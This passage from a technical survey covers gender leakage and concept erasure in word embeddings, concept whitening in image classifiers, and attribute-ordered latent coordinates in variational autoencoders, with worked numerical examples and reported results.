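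These tests partly recover ordinary meaning. In the vectors used for the post-hoc test, the most biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" at one end and "rookie" and "training camp" at the other. Any embedding that separates childcare from sport will let a classifier guess many of the labels. The results are strong evidence that GN-GloVe vectors are not neutral, but they don't show how much gender information a better method could remove without losing ordinary meaning.

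### Whether the tests left the coordinate out

Gonen and Goldberg note that a user can exclude the gender coordinate, but they do not say whether they excluded it in their own tests. If they kept it, the classifier may have read gender from that coordinate, where GN-GloVe stores it. Wang and colleagues ran the clustering test with and without the gender coordinate, on the top 100, 500 and 1,000 male and female words.

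| Match between clusters and labels (%) | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe, coordinate kept | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| GN-GloVe, coordinate dropped | 100.0 | 99.7 | 88.5 |
| Post-hoc projection | 59.0 | 62.1 | 68.1 |

The match never fell below 99.9% when the coordinate was kept. Gonen and Goldberg report 85.6%, so they probably dropped it, though the two teams' word lists were not identical. Either way, the third row shows substantial leakage into the other coordinates.

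Post-hoc projection did much better here than in Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, so how much gender information remains depends heavily on the vectors and words tested. Low agreement between clusters and gender labels is weak evidence that the information is gone, because k-means follows the largest differences among the vectors, which may not involve gender. A classifier trained on gender labels can find smaller differences.

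GN-GloVe may leak more than post-hoc projection on this test because the GloVe term trains the vectors to reproduce the text's co-occurrence counts throughout training. If J_E penalises one direction, training can store the same similarities between words in the many directions that remain. Post-hoc projection happens after training, so no further training restores the information it removes.

### How weak traces add up

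This kind of leakage can occur in the two-entry example above. With v_g at (0.4, 0.6), "nurse" at (−0.3, 0.2), "receptionist" at (−0.6, 0.4) and "captain" at (0.3, −0.2) all have a dot product of zero with v_g, so J_E is zero for all three. But "nurse" and "receptionist" lie on one side of the origin and "captain" on the other, so a linear classifier can separate the first two from the third.

A larger space has more coordinates in which such traces can remain. Suppose that in each of 299 coordinates, the averages of male-leaning and female-leaning words differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. If the coordinates vary independently and follow a bell curve, guessing a word's leaning from any one of them is right 54% of the time, while a classifier that adds up all 299 is right 96% of the time. A penalty against one direction leaves most of this information intact unless that direction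 happens to line up with the difference between the two groups' averages across all the coordinates.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, compared two ways of choosing which gender directions to remove from GloVe vectors. When they removed ten directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "mother" and "father", a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender leaning with 80.7% accuracy. When they removed ten directions learned from thousands of labelled words, accuracy was 54.4%.

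### Erasure methods that rule out linear readers

The learned directions come from iterative null-space projection (INLP). Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept, subtract each vector's component along the classifier's direction, and train a new classifier on what is left. They repeat this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced classifier accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

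Each round of INLP removes a dimension, and many of the rounds are unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, subtracted only the component along the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector, and achieved in one step what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. In the example with 299 coordinates, this step would remove the whole difference. Removing one direction can therefore hide gender from linear classifiers even when it is spread over many coordinates. That direction has to come from the words that the designer wants to neutralise, whereas v_g comes from pairs like "father" and "mother".

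*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule. If all groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (these include the usual training losses for classifiers). This follows because a linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's average vector. Conversely, if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

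LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance. It first rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, then removes the directions that correlate with the concept and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, it removes one direction. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early transformer. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

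Erasing gender with LEACE did little damage to other information. On short biographies, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What remains readable after linear erasure

A nonlinear classifier can recover gender even when the male and female words have the same average. For example, if the male words in some direction sit at −1 and 1 in equal numbers, and the female words all sit at 0, both groups average 0, but squaring the component separates them perfectly. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one failed attempt at nonlinear recovery does not rule out leakage.

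The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the erasure. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear classifier trained on those vectors will fail by construction, so its failure is no evidence of whether the erasure works on new vectors. A useful test needs examples that were not used to compute the erasure.

The third limit concerns groups within the data. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender can be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among nurses alone. Later, He and colleagues proved that when a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are associated, no erasure can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group without also destroying the linear information about the task.

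For example, suppose 90 of 100 nurses and 20 of 100 surgeons are women. In some direction, every nurse has a component of 1 and every surgeon has 0, so gender can't be read from it within either job. Of the 110 women, 90 are nurses, so women average 0.82, while men average 0.11. An eraser that must equalise these averages can give nurses and surgeons the same component, which destroys the information about jobs. It can instead lower every woman's component by 0.71, but this puts female nurses at 0.29 and leaves male nurses at 1, so gender becomes readable among nurses.

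This also clarifies the dispute over GN-GloVe. Some of the gender information in "nurse" comes from the word being about nursing, and no method can remove that part while keeping the meaning. Any further gender information, which separates words about the same subject, is a fairer measure of leakage. Gonen and Goldberg's tests measure the two together.

He and colleagues measured the second kind in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant instead equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the task accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, but the diagnosis still gives some information about whether the patient has a tube.

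Researchers have also tried to prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering an erased concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can do this in general without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that includes nonlinear relations. In a later comparison on BERT vectors of biographies, this method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 61%.

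That comparison comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The paper's method kept about 74% at the same level of gender accuracy. The method trains an encoder to produce a vector that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that vector plus the concept's label. The paper proves that if the rebuilding is perfect and the independence complete, no reader of any kind can recover the concept from the vector, and all other information is preserved. Real training only approaches these conditions. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information in the original, which is not true of gender and profession.

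## Concept whitening in image classifiers

Each layer of an image classifier has its own latent space and can represent the same concept differently. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a module that gives named concepts their own axes at a chosen layer. The module replaces a batch-normalisation layer, which shifts and scales every axis to have mean zero and variance one. Concept whitening does this too, but also removes the correlations between axes and rotates the space so that chosen axes point towards the named concepts.

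### Whitening, then rotating

Correlated axes make directions hard to interpret. If the latent vectors form a long, thin cloud, two unrelated concepts near the same end of it have vectors that point almost the same way. Whitening makes the cloud equally wide in every direction. Let μ be the average latent vector and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair. The whitened version of a vector z is

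ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Suppose four images have the vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) after subtracting the average. Each entry has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so the correlation is 0.8. A whitening matrix W with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) turns these vectors into (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose entries have variance 1 and covariance 0. The same W turns the concept averages (4, 2) and (2, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8, into the perpendicular vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2).

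Whitening does not determine the data's orientation, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Their covariance matrix is the identity matrix I, and multiplying every vector by Qᵀ, where Q is a rotation matrix, gives a covariance of QᵀIQ = QᵀQ = I. If four whitened images lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and only the first shows an airplane, rotating them 45 degrees clockwise puts the airplane on the first axis, at (1.41, 0). The others move to (−1.41, 0), (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41), and the entries still have variance 1 and covariance 0.

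To choose the rotation, Chen and colleagues collect example images for each of k concepts. Write mⱼ for the average whitened vector of concept j's examples and qⱼ for column j of Q, which is the axis for that concept. The module maximises

q₁ · m₁ + … + qₖ · mₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I.

The condition keeps the axes perpendicular, so two concepts cannot share one. The remaining axes have no assigned concept.

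### Training in turns

Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on its main task for 20 batches while Q stays fixed. The second updates Q using a small batch of images for each concept while everything else stays fixed. These concept images can come from a separate dataset with no labels for the main task.

An ordinary gradient step would leave the columns of Q no longer perpendicular, so the update uses a formula called the Cayley transform:

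Q ← (I + ½ηA)⁻¹ (I − ½ηA) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ,

where G is the gradient and η the step size. Transposing A only changes its sign, which ensures that the matrix multiplying Q is orthogonal and that Q stays orthogonal too.

Concept whitening combines a hard constraint, which keeps the latent space white whatever the weights are, with a separate alignment objective, rather than adding a simple penalty to the task loss. The alignment objective changes only the rotation matrix Q, so it turns the axes towards the examples, whereas an attraction term pulls the examples towards an anchor. The layers before the module learn only from the task loss, and nothing directly makes a concept's examples cluster more tightly. The rotation still affects the task, because image classifiers usually set negative entries to zero after normalising, and the later layers must adapt to the new axes.

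In a convolutional network, each axis has a map of values, one for each location in the image. Whitening treats the values at each location as a separate vector. Chen and colleagues get one number per image by taking the largest value in each small region of the map and averaging these values.

### Little change in accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested four image classifiers on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The concepts were objects such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", cropped from photographs in another collection, MS COCO. They took trained networks, replaced one normalisation layer in each with a concept whitening module, and trained for one more epoch. The figures below are averages over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts, and over different positions of the module. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's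 best guess is right. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right scene is among the five best guesses, was about 84 to 85% and changed by at most 0.4 points.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy (%), original | Top-1 with concept whitening | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 |

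The small gains in the last two rows may come from the additional epoch. Accuracy also fell slightly when the module was placed deeper in the network, which the averages don't show. In ResNet18, top-1 accuracy was about 54.0% with the module in an early layer but 53.5% in the sixteenth, one point below the original network. The concept axes worked best in the sixteenth layer.

Raising the number of concepts from three to nine reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Nine is very few for a layer with 512 axes, so these results don't show how naming most of the axes, as Koç and colleagues did with their thesaurus categories, would affect accuracy.

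### Comparing the axes with post-hoc vectors

The main measure of purity was the AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept has a higher value on the concept's axis than a random image of another object. In ResNet18, the AUC rose from 0.82 in the second layer to 0.99 in the sixteenth for "airplane", from 0.69 to 0.91 for "bed" and from 0.76 to 0.97 for "person". Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the named axes generally scored higher than two types of post-hoc concept vector, including concept activation vectors, and higher than the best single axis of an unmodified network.

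The comparison with post-hoc vectors was slightly uneven. Chen and colleagues trained those vectors to separate cropped objects from whole scenes, then tested whether they separated one cropped object from 79 others. A vector that mostly detects cropping would do badly on this test. Concept whitening learned seven concepts at once on perpendicular axes, so its training included telling some of the cropped objects apart.

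A second test measured the average cosine similarity between the latent vectors of images of different concepts. The similarity was about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with an added loss that made each of the first few axes detect its assigned concept. The similarity was still about 0.74, so training an axis to detect a concept does not by itself separate the concepts' latent vectors.

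### What the axes showed at different depths

When the module was in the second layer, the top images on the "airplane" axis were mostly white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours, and the "person" axis to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. An early layer can't recognise a bed, so the rotation aligns each axis with the simple features that best match the example images. By the twelfth layer, the "horse" axis responded to shapes like horses' legs and the "person" axis to hands and faces. In the sixteenth layer, the top images on each axis showed the intended object.

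One photograph of a bed with blue covers ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis in early layers, but lower in deeper layers. But descriptions of early layers depend on how the activation map is reduced to one number. With a plain average over all locations, the "person" axis in the second layer favoured dense textures instead of streaks of light.

Researchers can also use named axes to measure how much the classifier relies on a concept. Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on one axis among the test images and divided the new loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means shuffling the axis did not change the loss. Shuffling the "airplane" axis greatly affected the recognition of airfields but not of bedrooms.

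Chen and colleagues also trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions in 9,058 images, with axes for "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm wide". Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 72.26%, compared with 71.65% for the ordinary network. The age axis had a ratio of about 1, while the size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no assigned concept. Its strongest responses were mostly at the borders of lesions, and doctors use irregular borders as a sign of melanoma. Chen and colleagues suggest making irregular borders a named concept, which would require a doctor to label the images.

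### Correlated concepts on uncorrelated axes

The main objection to the method is that real concepts often occur together. Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs show an airplane, 50 show sky and 40 show both. Ideally, each axis would read 1 when its concept is present and −1 when it is absent. These readings have a correlation of 0.6, but whitening requires a correlation of zero. If the latent space contains only these two readings, whitening and the alignment objective therefore move them away from their ideal values.

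| Photograph | Number | Airplane axis | Sky axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane and sky | 40 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Airplane, no sky | 10 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Sky, no airplane | 10 | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| Neither | 40 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

An airplane in a hangar now scores twice as high on the airplane axis as one in flight. This distortion does not lower the AUC, which is a perfect 1 for both axes because every photograph with the concept still ranks above every photograph without it.

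If the designer names only "airplane" in this example, the alignment objective finds an axis that reads 1 for every airplane and −1 for everything else. But this works only because the two original readings have no error. When a layer can't recognise airplanes reliably, sky is useful evidence of an airplane, and an axis that points towards the average airplane image will partly measure sky. *ConceptBasis* (2026) makes this criticism of concept whitening. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support it, since the airplane axis in the second layer favoured blue backgrounds. A sunset photograph also scored higher on the airplane axis in deeper layers, perhaps because it showed sky.

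An image can have high values on two concept axes even though the axes are uncorrelated. In the experiments, photographs of a person in bed had high values on both the "person" and "bed" axes. The requirement that axes be uncorrelated applies to the whole dataset, so an individual image can combine any concepts, but the values are distorted when a combination is common.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, giving "airplane" and "sky" as their example. They propose assigning several axes to each general topic and allowing correlations within a topic but not between topics. The covariance matrix would then be block-diagonal instead of the identity.

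*Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) also divides the latent space by topic. Each general concept gets its own subspace, and detailed concepts such as "blue wing" and "blue tail" compete for axes only within the subspace of their general concept. In the original method, all concepts compete in a single rotation.

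Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange related concepts in a tree of categories. They used 9,173 photographs of 21 kinds of agricultural object. Their alignment objective turns each subcategory's axis partly towards images of its parent category. A separate loss keeps images of sibling categories, such as two varieties of apple, at least a set distance apart, but closer to each other than to images from a neighbouring branch.

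With the original method, nearly all images fell in the same corner of a plot whose axes were "Melrose apple" and "Fuji apple". The tree version separated the varieties better. Both methods had an accuracy of about 69% with ResNet50. The axes in the tree version are still perpendicular, and much of the added structure comes from the distance loss, which is an ordinary penalty on the latent vectors.

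*ConceptBasis* replaces the rotation with a regression on all the concept labels at once, which estimates the effect of "airplane" while holding "sky" constant. This can work only if the dataset has labels for sky and some images show airplanes without sky.

### Information that whitening leaves on the wrong axis

Whitening removes the correlation between axes, but uncorrelated axes can still share information. In the example with four images, the rotated vectors were (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41). The two entries are uncorrelated, but the second is zero whenever the first is nonzero.

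In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage with handwritten digits from 1 to 6. The network had to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They assigned axes to "is a 1" and "is a 2", but not to "is a 3". In most runs, only one of the two named axes reached an AUC above 0.8. They chose a run in which both exceeded 0.9 and which also passed Chen and colleagues' other two checks, low correlation between axes and low similarity between concepts.

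They then trained a small network to recognise the digits from the map of a single axis. It could identify any of the three concepts from any axis, named or not, with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would already be right about 83% of the time, because each digit makes up about a sixth of the images. Even so, each axis clearly held information about digits other than its own.

The AUC did not detect this leakage because it uses one summary number per axis, while the later layers of the classifier receive the whole map. The leakage also makes the classifier's weights a less reliable measure of a concept's importance. The digits 1 and 2 matter equally for the task, but the final weights on their axes were 0.874 and 0.056.

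A fair test of leakage has to allow for concepts that go together in the data. As *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, a model is at fault only if its learned concepts are more correlated than the real ones. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, built a score on this principle. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict the second concept from the learned representation of the first, and another to predict it from the true label of the first. The score is

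(2/k) · √(sum of squared differences between the two AUCs over all pairs),

where k is the number of concepts and the pairs include each concept with itself. A score of 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible. In the 100 photographs above, the true label "airplane" predicts sky with an AUC of 0.8, and the reverse is also 0.8. If each axis recognises its own concept perfectly but predicts the other with an AUC of 0.95, the score is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21.

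On simple generated images, concept whitening scored as badly as methods that learn without concept labels, or worse. Models that must make every prediction through named concept units scored best. The ranking was the same for independent and strongly correlated concepts, so correlation between concepts cannot be the only cause of concept whitening's low scores. Whole maps were less pure than the single numbers summarising them, which agrees with the results of Mahinpei and colleagues. Passing only the summary number to later layers would prevent one form of leakage, but those layers would lose information about where in the image a concept appears.

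### Other kinds of network

Whitening and rotation need only latent vectors and examples of each concept, so the method is not limited to images. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) used it in a network that predicts where a person will go next in a simulated rescue mission in Minecraft. The concepts were possible reasons for a choice, and the data came from 75 recorded missions. Oguntola and colleagues report that concept whitening can improve predictions considerably under the right conditions.

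*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a version for graph neural networks, which process objects as points joined by links. It aligns axes with molecular properties for use in drug discovery. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) adapts that code to crystals. Its training loss also includes a weighted concept term, so this version does use a penalty. On 33,520 crystal structures, the model identified how the layers stack with 84.94% accuracy, compared with 85.58% for ordinary batch normalisation.

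Joseph and colleagues argue that concept whitening makes training more robust. With very noisy concept values, accuracy fell to about 72% with concept whitening and to about 68% with the ordinary network. In another comparison, they reduced the weight of the concept term to 0.0001, and the ordinary network's accuracy also dropped to about 68%. A term that small should hardly affect training, so the drop may reflect an unstable run.

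A second task, predicting magnetism, used nine physical concepts. The best-matching axes accounted for about 60% of the variation in simple electron counts and 40 to 50% of the variation in the strength of magnetic interactions. Because the best match could be any axis in the network, this is a weaker test than checking the axis assigned to each concept.

*Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) reuses the whitening formula in a method that changes a model's latent vectors to make its answers safer. The method applies whitening as a post-processing step, so unlike the image classifiers, the model does not learn its task in the whitened space.

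## Measurable attributes ordered along the coordinates of a variational autoencoder

Many concepts come in degrees, such as the number of notes in a melody or the thickness of a handwritten digit. Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, assigned each such attribute to one coordinate of a latent space and trained the network so that the coordinate rises with the attribute. The network also generates data, so a user can raise a digit's "thickness" coordinate and get an image of a thicker digit.

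### Why the standard prior leaves the axes open

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that vector. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. Training minimises

L = L_recon + β · L_KL,

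where L_recon is the reconstruction error and L_KL measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a fixed prior. The standard prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every coordinate, and each coordinate then adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to L_KL. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing, but if it has these values for every input, it gives the decoder no information. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs 2.3. After training, a user can generate new data by drawing a latent vector from the prior and decoding it.

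The probability of a vector under this prior depends only on its length, so (3, 4) and (5, 0) are equally likely and the prior doesn't distinguish between axes. The encoder's noise weakens this symmetry, because each coordinate has its own σ. In β-VAE, a version with a larger β, the coordinates tend to vary more independently, but reconstruction is often worse. Swapping two coordinates or reversing one still leaves the loss unchanged, so the designer can't know in advance which coordinate an attribute will follow, or in which direction. When Pati and Lerch trained a β-VAE on folk melodies, one coordinate followed the rise and fall of the melody well, but in reverse.

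### A penalty on the order of pairs

The attribute-regularised VAE (AR-VAE) of Pati and Lerch adds a penalty for each pair of examples i and j in a training batch:

|tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ)|.

Here z is an example's value on the chosen coordinate and a is its attribute value. The function sgn gives 1 if example i has more of the attribute than the other example in the pair, −1 if it has less and 0 if the two are equal. Tanh maps the coordinate difference to between −1 and 1. Training averages the penalty over all pairs and multiplies it by a weight γ. Each attribute has its own coordinate and penalty.

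Suppose three digits have strokes 2, 3 and 6 pixels wide, and lie at 0.5, −0.5 and 1 on the thickness coordinate. With δ = 1, the penalties are:

| Pair (stroke widths) | Coordinate difference | tanh | Sign of attribute difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.76 | −1 | 1.76 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.5 | −0.46 | −1 | 0.54 |
| 3 and 6 | −1.5 | −0.91 | −1 | 0.09 |

The average is 0.80, mostly because the first two digits are in the wrong order. Swapping their positions reduces it to 0.29. If the thickest stroke were 60 pixels wide instead of 6, none of these numbers would change, so the penalty fixes the order of the digits but not the scale of the coordinate.

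A larger δ lets examples be closer together. With δ = 10, a gap of 0.2 in the right order already gives a tanh of 0.96. But tanh is then almost flat at larger gaps, so a pair one unit apart in the wrong order has a penalty of nearly 2 and almost no gradient to correct it, and the order must be learned mostly from closer pairs.

### Fixing the rate of change

An earlier method, *GLSR-VAE* (Hadjeres, Nielsen and Pachet, 2017), did fix the scale. They trained a VAE with 12 latent coordinates on two-bar melodies from Bach chorales. They added a penalty that grows with the squared difference between 2 and the rate at which the expected number of notes in the output changes along the first coordinate, so moving one unit along it should add about two notes. The number of notes rose steadily along the coordinate, and reconstruction accuracy fell by about 1%.

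The target rate has to suit the prior. About 95% of the prior lies between −2 and 2 on each coordinate, so a rate of 2 covers about 8 notes in that range, while a rate of 5 would cover 20. When Hadjeres and colleagues raised the target rate to 5, the latent space split into two sharply separated regions instead of changing gradually. Their method also needs a differentiable function that calculates the attribute, whereas Pati and Lerch's method needs only the attribute values.

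The two penalties also train different parts of the network. Hadjeres and colleagues penalise a property of the decoder's output, so their penalty trains the decoder directly. The ordering penalty depends only on the latent vectors, so it trains the encoder, and the decoder learns to use the coordinate only to the extent that doing so helps reconstruction.

### Shapes, digits and melodies

Pati and Lerch tested AR-VAE on about 700,000 images of simple shapes and on 70,000 handwritten digits measured for attributes such as thickness, slant and width. They also used single bars of music from about 350 Bach chorales and 20,000 Scottish and Irish folk melodies. The musical attributes were note density, pitch range, contour (how far the melody moves up or down) and rhythmic complexity, which gives more weight to notes off the beat.

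They used an interpretability score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how well each coordinate alone predicted its attribute. On the folk melodies, the score was about 0.99 for three attributes and 0.83 for rhythmic complexity. AR-VAE scored higher than β-VAE on all four datasets, but part of this advantage comes from the attribute labels, which β-VAE did not receive.

AR-VAE improved less on a score that compares the two coordinates most informative about an attribute. Pati and Lerch infer that other coordinates still carried much information about the attributes, which is the kind of leakage found in GN-GloVe. The ordering penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the decoder draws strokes with a thickness of 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, and both coordinates rise with thickness in the training data. Then z₁ can order the data perfectly by thickness, but a user who raises z₁ alone gets only half the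 expected change.

AR-VAE reconstructed shapes about as accurately as β-VAE, digits more accurately, and music less accurately, especially on the small Bach dataset. The improvement on digits may not come from the ordering penalty, because in at least one digit experiment AR-VAE used β = 1 while the baseline used β = 4, and a higher β tends to harm reconstruction. Within AR-VAE, stronger ordering made reconstruction slightly less accurate once γ exceeded 1.

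Pati and Lerch then moved one coordinate at a time from −4 to 4 and decoded the results. AR-VAE could rotate a shape without changing it into another, but β-VAE could not. Digits became thicker or more slanted but usually remained the same digit. To check this, they made 60 altered versions of each of 10,000 test digits and gave them to a separate classifier. The classifier recognised the original digit significantly more often with AR-VAE than with β-VAE.

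In music, moving along a coordinate usually increased the chosen attribute as intended, but the generated bars were not always in the same key. This problem was more noticeable with AR-VAE than with β-VAE. Models that ordered only one attribute tended to produce more coherent music, so part of the problem seems to come from fixing several coordinates at once.

Rhythmic complexity did not rise reliably along its coordinate in the folk model. It had a correlation of about 0.89 with note density because, as the two attributes are defined, adding a note to a bar raises both. Moving a note off the beat raises only the complexity. The training data must contain few bars with high complexity and low density, so the decoder is rarely trained on latent vectors that combine them. Concept whitening had a similar difficulty with correlated concepts. Pati and Lerch suggest training separate models for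 such attributes, though they doubt that a useful generator needs independent control over them.

### Heart scans

Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, applied the ordering penalty to magnetic resonance images of the heart. They combined it with a larger β and added a small network that predicts from the latent vector whether the patient has had a heart attack. They trained the model on scans of 70 people and tested it on scans of another 30.

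The coordinates tracked their attributes closely. The interpretability score for heart wall thickness was 0.95, compared with 0.10 with β-VAE. It was 0.98 for gender, 0.93 for age and 0.70 for tobacco use. Raising a coordinate for size or shape visibly changed the heart in the decoded image. Moving the coordinates for age, gender or tobacco use made no visible difference, even though age and gender had high scores.

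Cetin and colleagues offer two explanations. The penalty may be unsuitable for attributes with only two values, a limitation that Pati and Lerch also note. Age also affects the shape of the heart, so the model can't easily show an older heart while every shape coordinate stays fixed. The shape coordinates may therefore already contain the information the decoder needs, in which case it would make little use of the age coordinate.

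The model classified 93% of the test patients correctly when it ordered clinical and shape attributes, and 97% when it ordered measurements of shape and texture calculated from the images. A β-VAE with the same kind of classifier but no ordering penalty reached 90%. The test set had 30 patients, so the improvement amounts to one or two more patients classified correctly. On a second dataset with equal numbers of healthy people and patients, the two versions of Attri-VAE scored only 55% and 58%, little better than guessing. This dataset used a different type of scan, which may account for much of the drop.

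### When the decoder does not follow the coordinate

In a later study, *Is Disentanglement enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) examined the gap between reading an attribute and controlling it. They compared three ways of assigning musical attributes to coordinates: the ordering penalty, a penalty that matches the coordinate to the attribute's actual value, and a linear classifier attached to each coordinate. They used artificial two-bar melodies with known properties, such as rhythm and scale. All three methods separated the attributes about equally well in the encoder's output and reconstructed more than 90% of the data correctly.

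With the ordering penalty, the encoder placed melodies in different scales at clearly different points on the scale coordinate, but moving a melody along that coordinate did not change its scale. Pati and Lerch also decoded 10,000 latent vectors for each method and checked whether the outputs had attribute values that occur in the dataset. On average across attributes, 24% of outputs did with the ordering penalty, 45% with the linear classifiers and 54% with value matching. The latent space therefore had large "holes", where the decoder's output is unpredictable.

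This test was hard for the ordering penalty because its attributes were categories. Pati and Lerch had to assign the arbitrary values 0, ½ and 1 to the three scales (major, harmonic minor and blues). The other two methods also did poorly on the scale attribute. Even so, the result shows that a well-ordered encoder doesn't guarantee a decoder that responds to the coordinate.

*Diagnosing Under-Development of Irreversible Processes in Video Generation* (2026) tests whether correcting an attribute's latent coordinate also corrects the decoded sequence. The attribute should only increase, but each test sequence contained a deliberate reversal, so the correction forced the coordinate to keep rising. This repaired the decoded sequence when an additional training term had separated the attribute from the other content. Without that term, the corrected coordinate rose throughout, but the reversal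 in the decoded sequence remained just as large. Changing the assigned coordinate may have no effect on the decoded attribute when other coordinates carry it.

Models that learn without attribute labels have a related problem. *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues, 2026) tested audio models with separate latent vectors for properties such as musical structure and timbre, and found that these vectors often held different information from what their designers intended.

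### Asking for a particular value

If training fixes only the order of an attribute's values along a coordinate, a composer who wants exactly eight notes in a bar doesn't know which coordinate value to enter. *Conditional Diffusion as Latent Constraints for Controllable Symbolic Music Generation* (Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini, 2025) compares how well three methods match the attributes of generated melodies to requested values. The first is the ordering penalty. The second is a penalty that pulls the coordinate towards the attribute's standardised value (its distance from the average in standard deviations). The third leaves a trained VAE unchanged and trains a separate diffusion model to turn random noise into latent vectors with the requested attribute.

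| Correlation between requested and obtained values | Contour | Note density | Pitch range | Rhythmic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering penalty | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.51 |
| Matching standardised values | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Separate diffusion model | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Pettenò and colleagues attribute the low correlations in the first row to the unknown relation between coordinate and attribute. This can't fully explain the result for pitch range, because any steadily increasing relation gives a positive correlation. The requested values probably fell largely where the coordinate had little effect or where the decoder was unreliable. The diffusion model's results also weaken the case for assigning coordinates in advance when the only goal is control. That model doesn't give any attribute its own axis, and users can add a new attribute without retraining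 the VAE.

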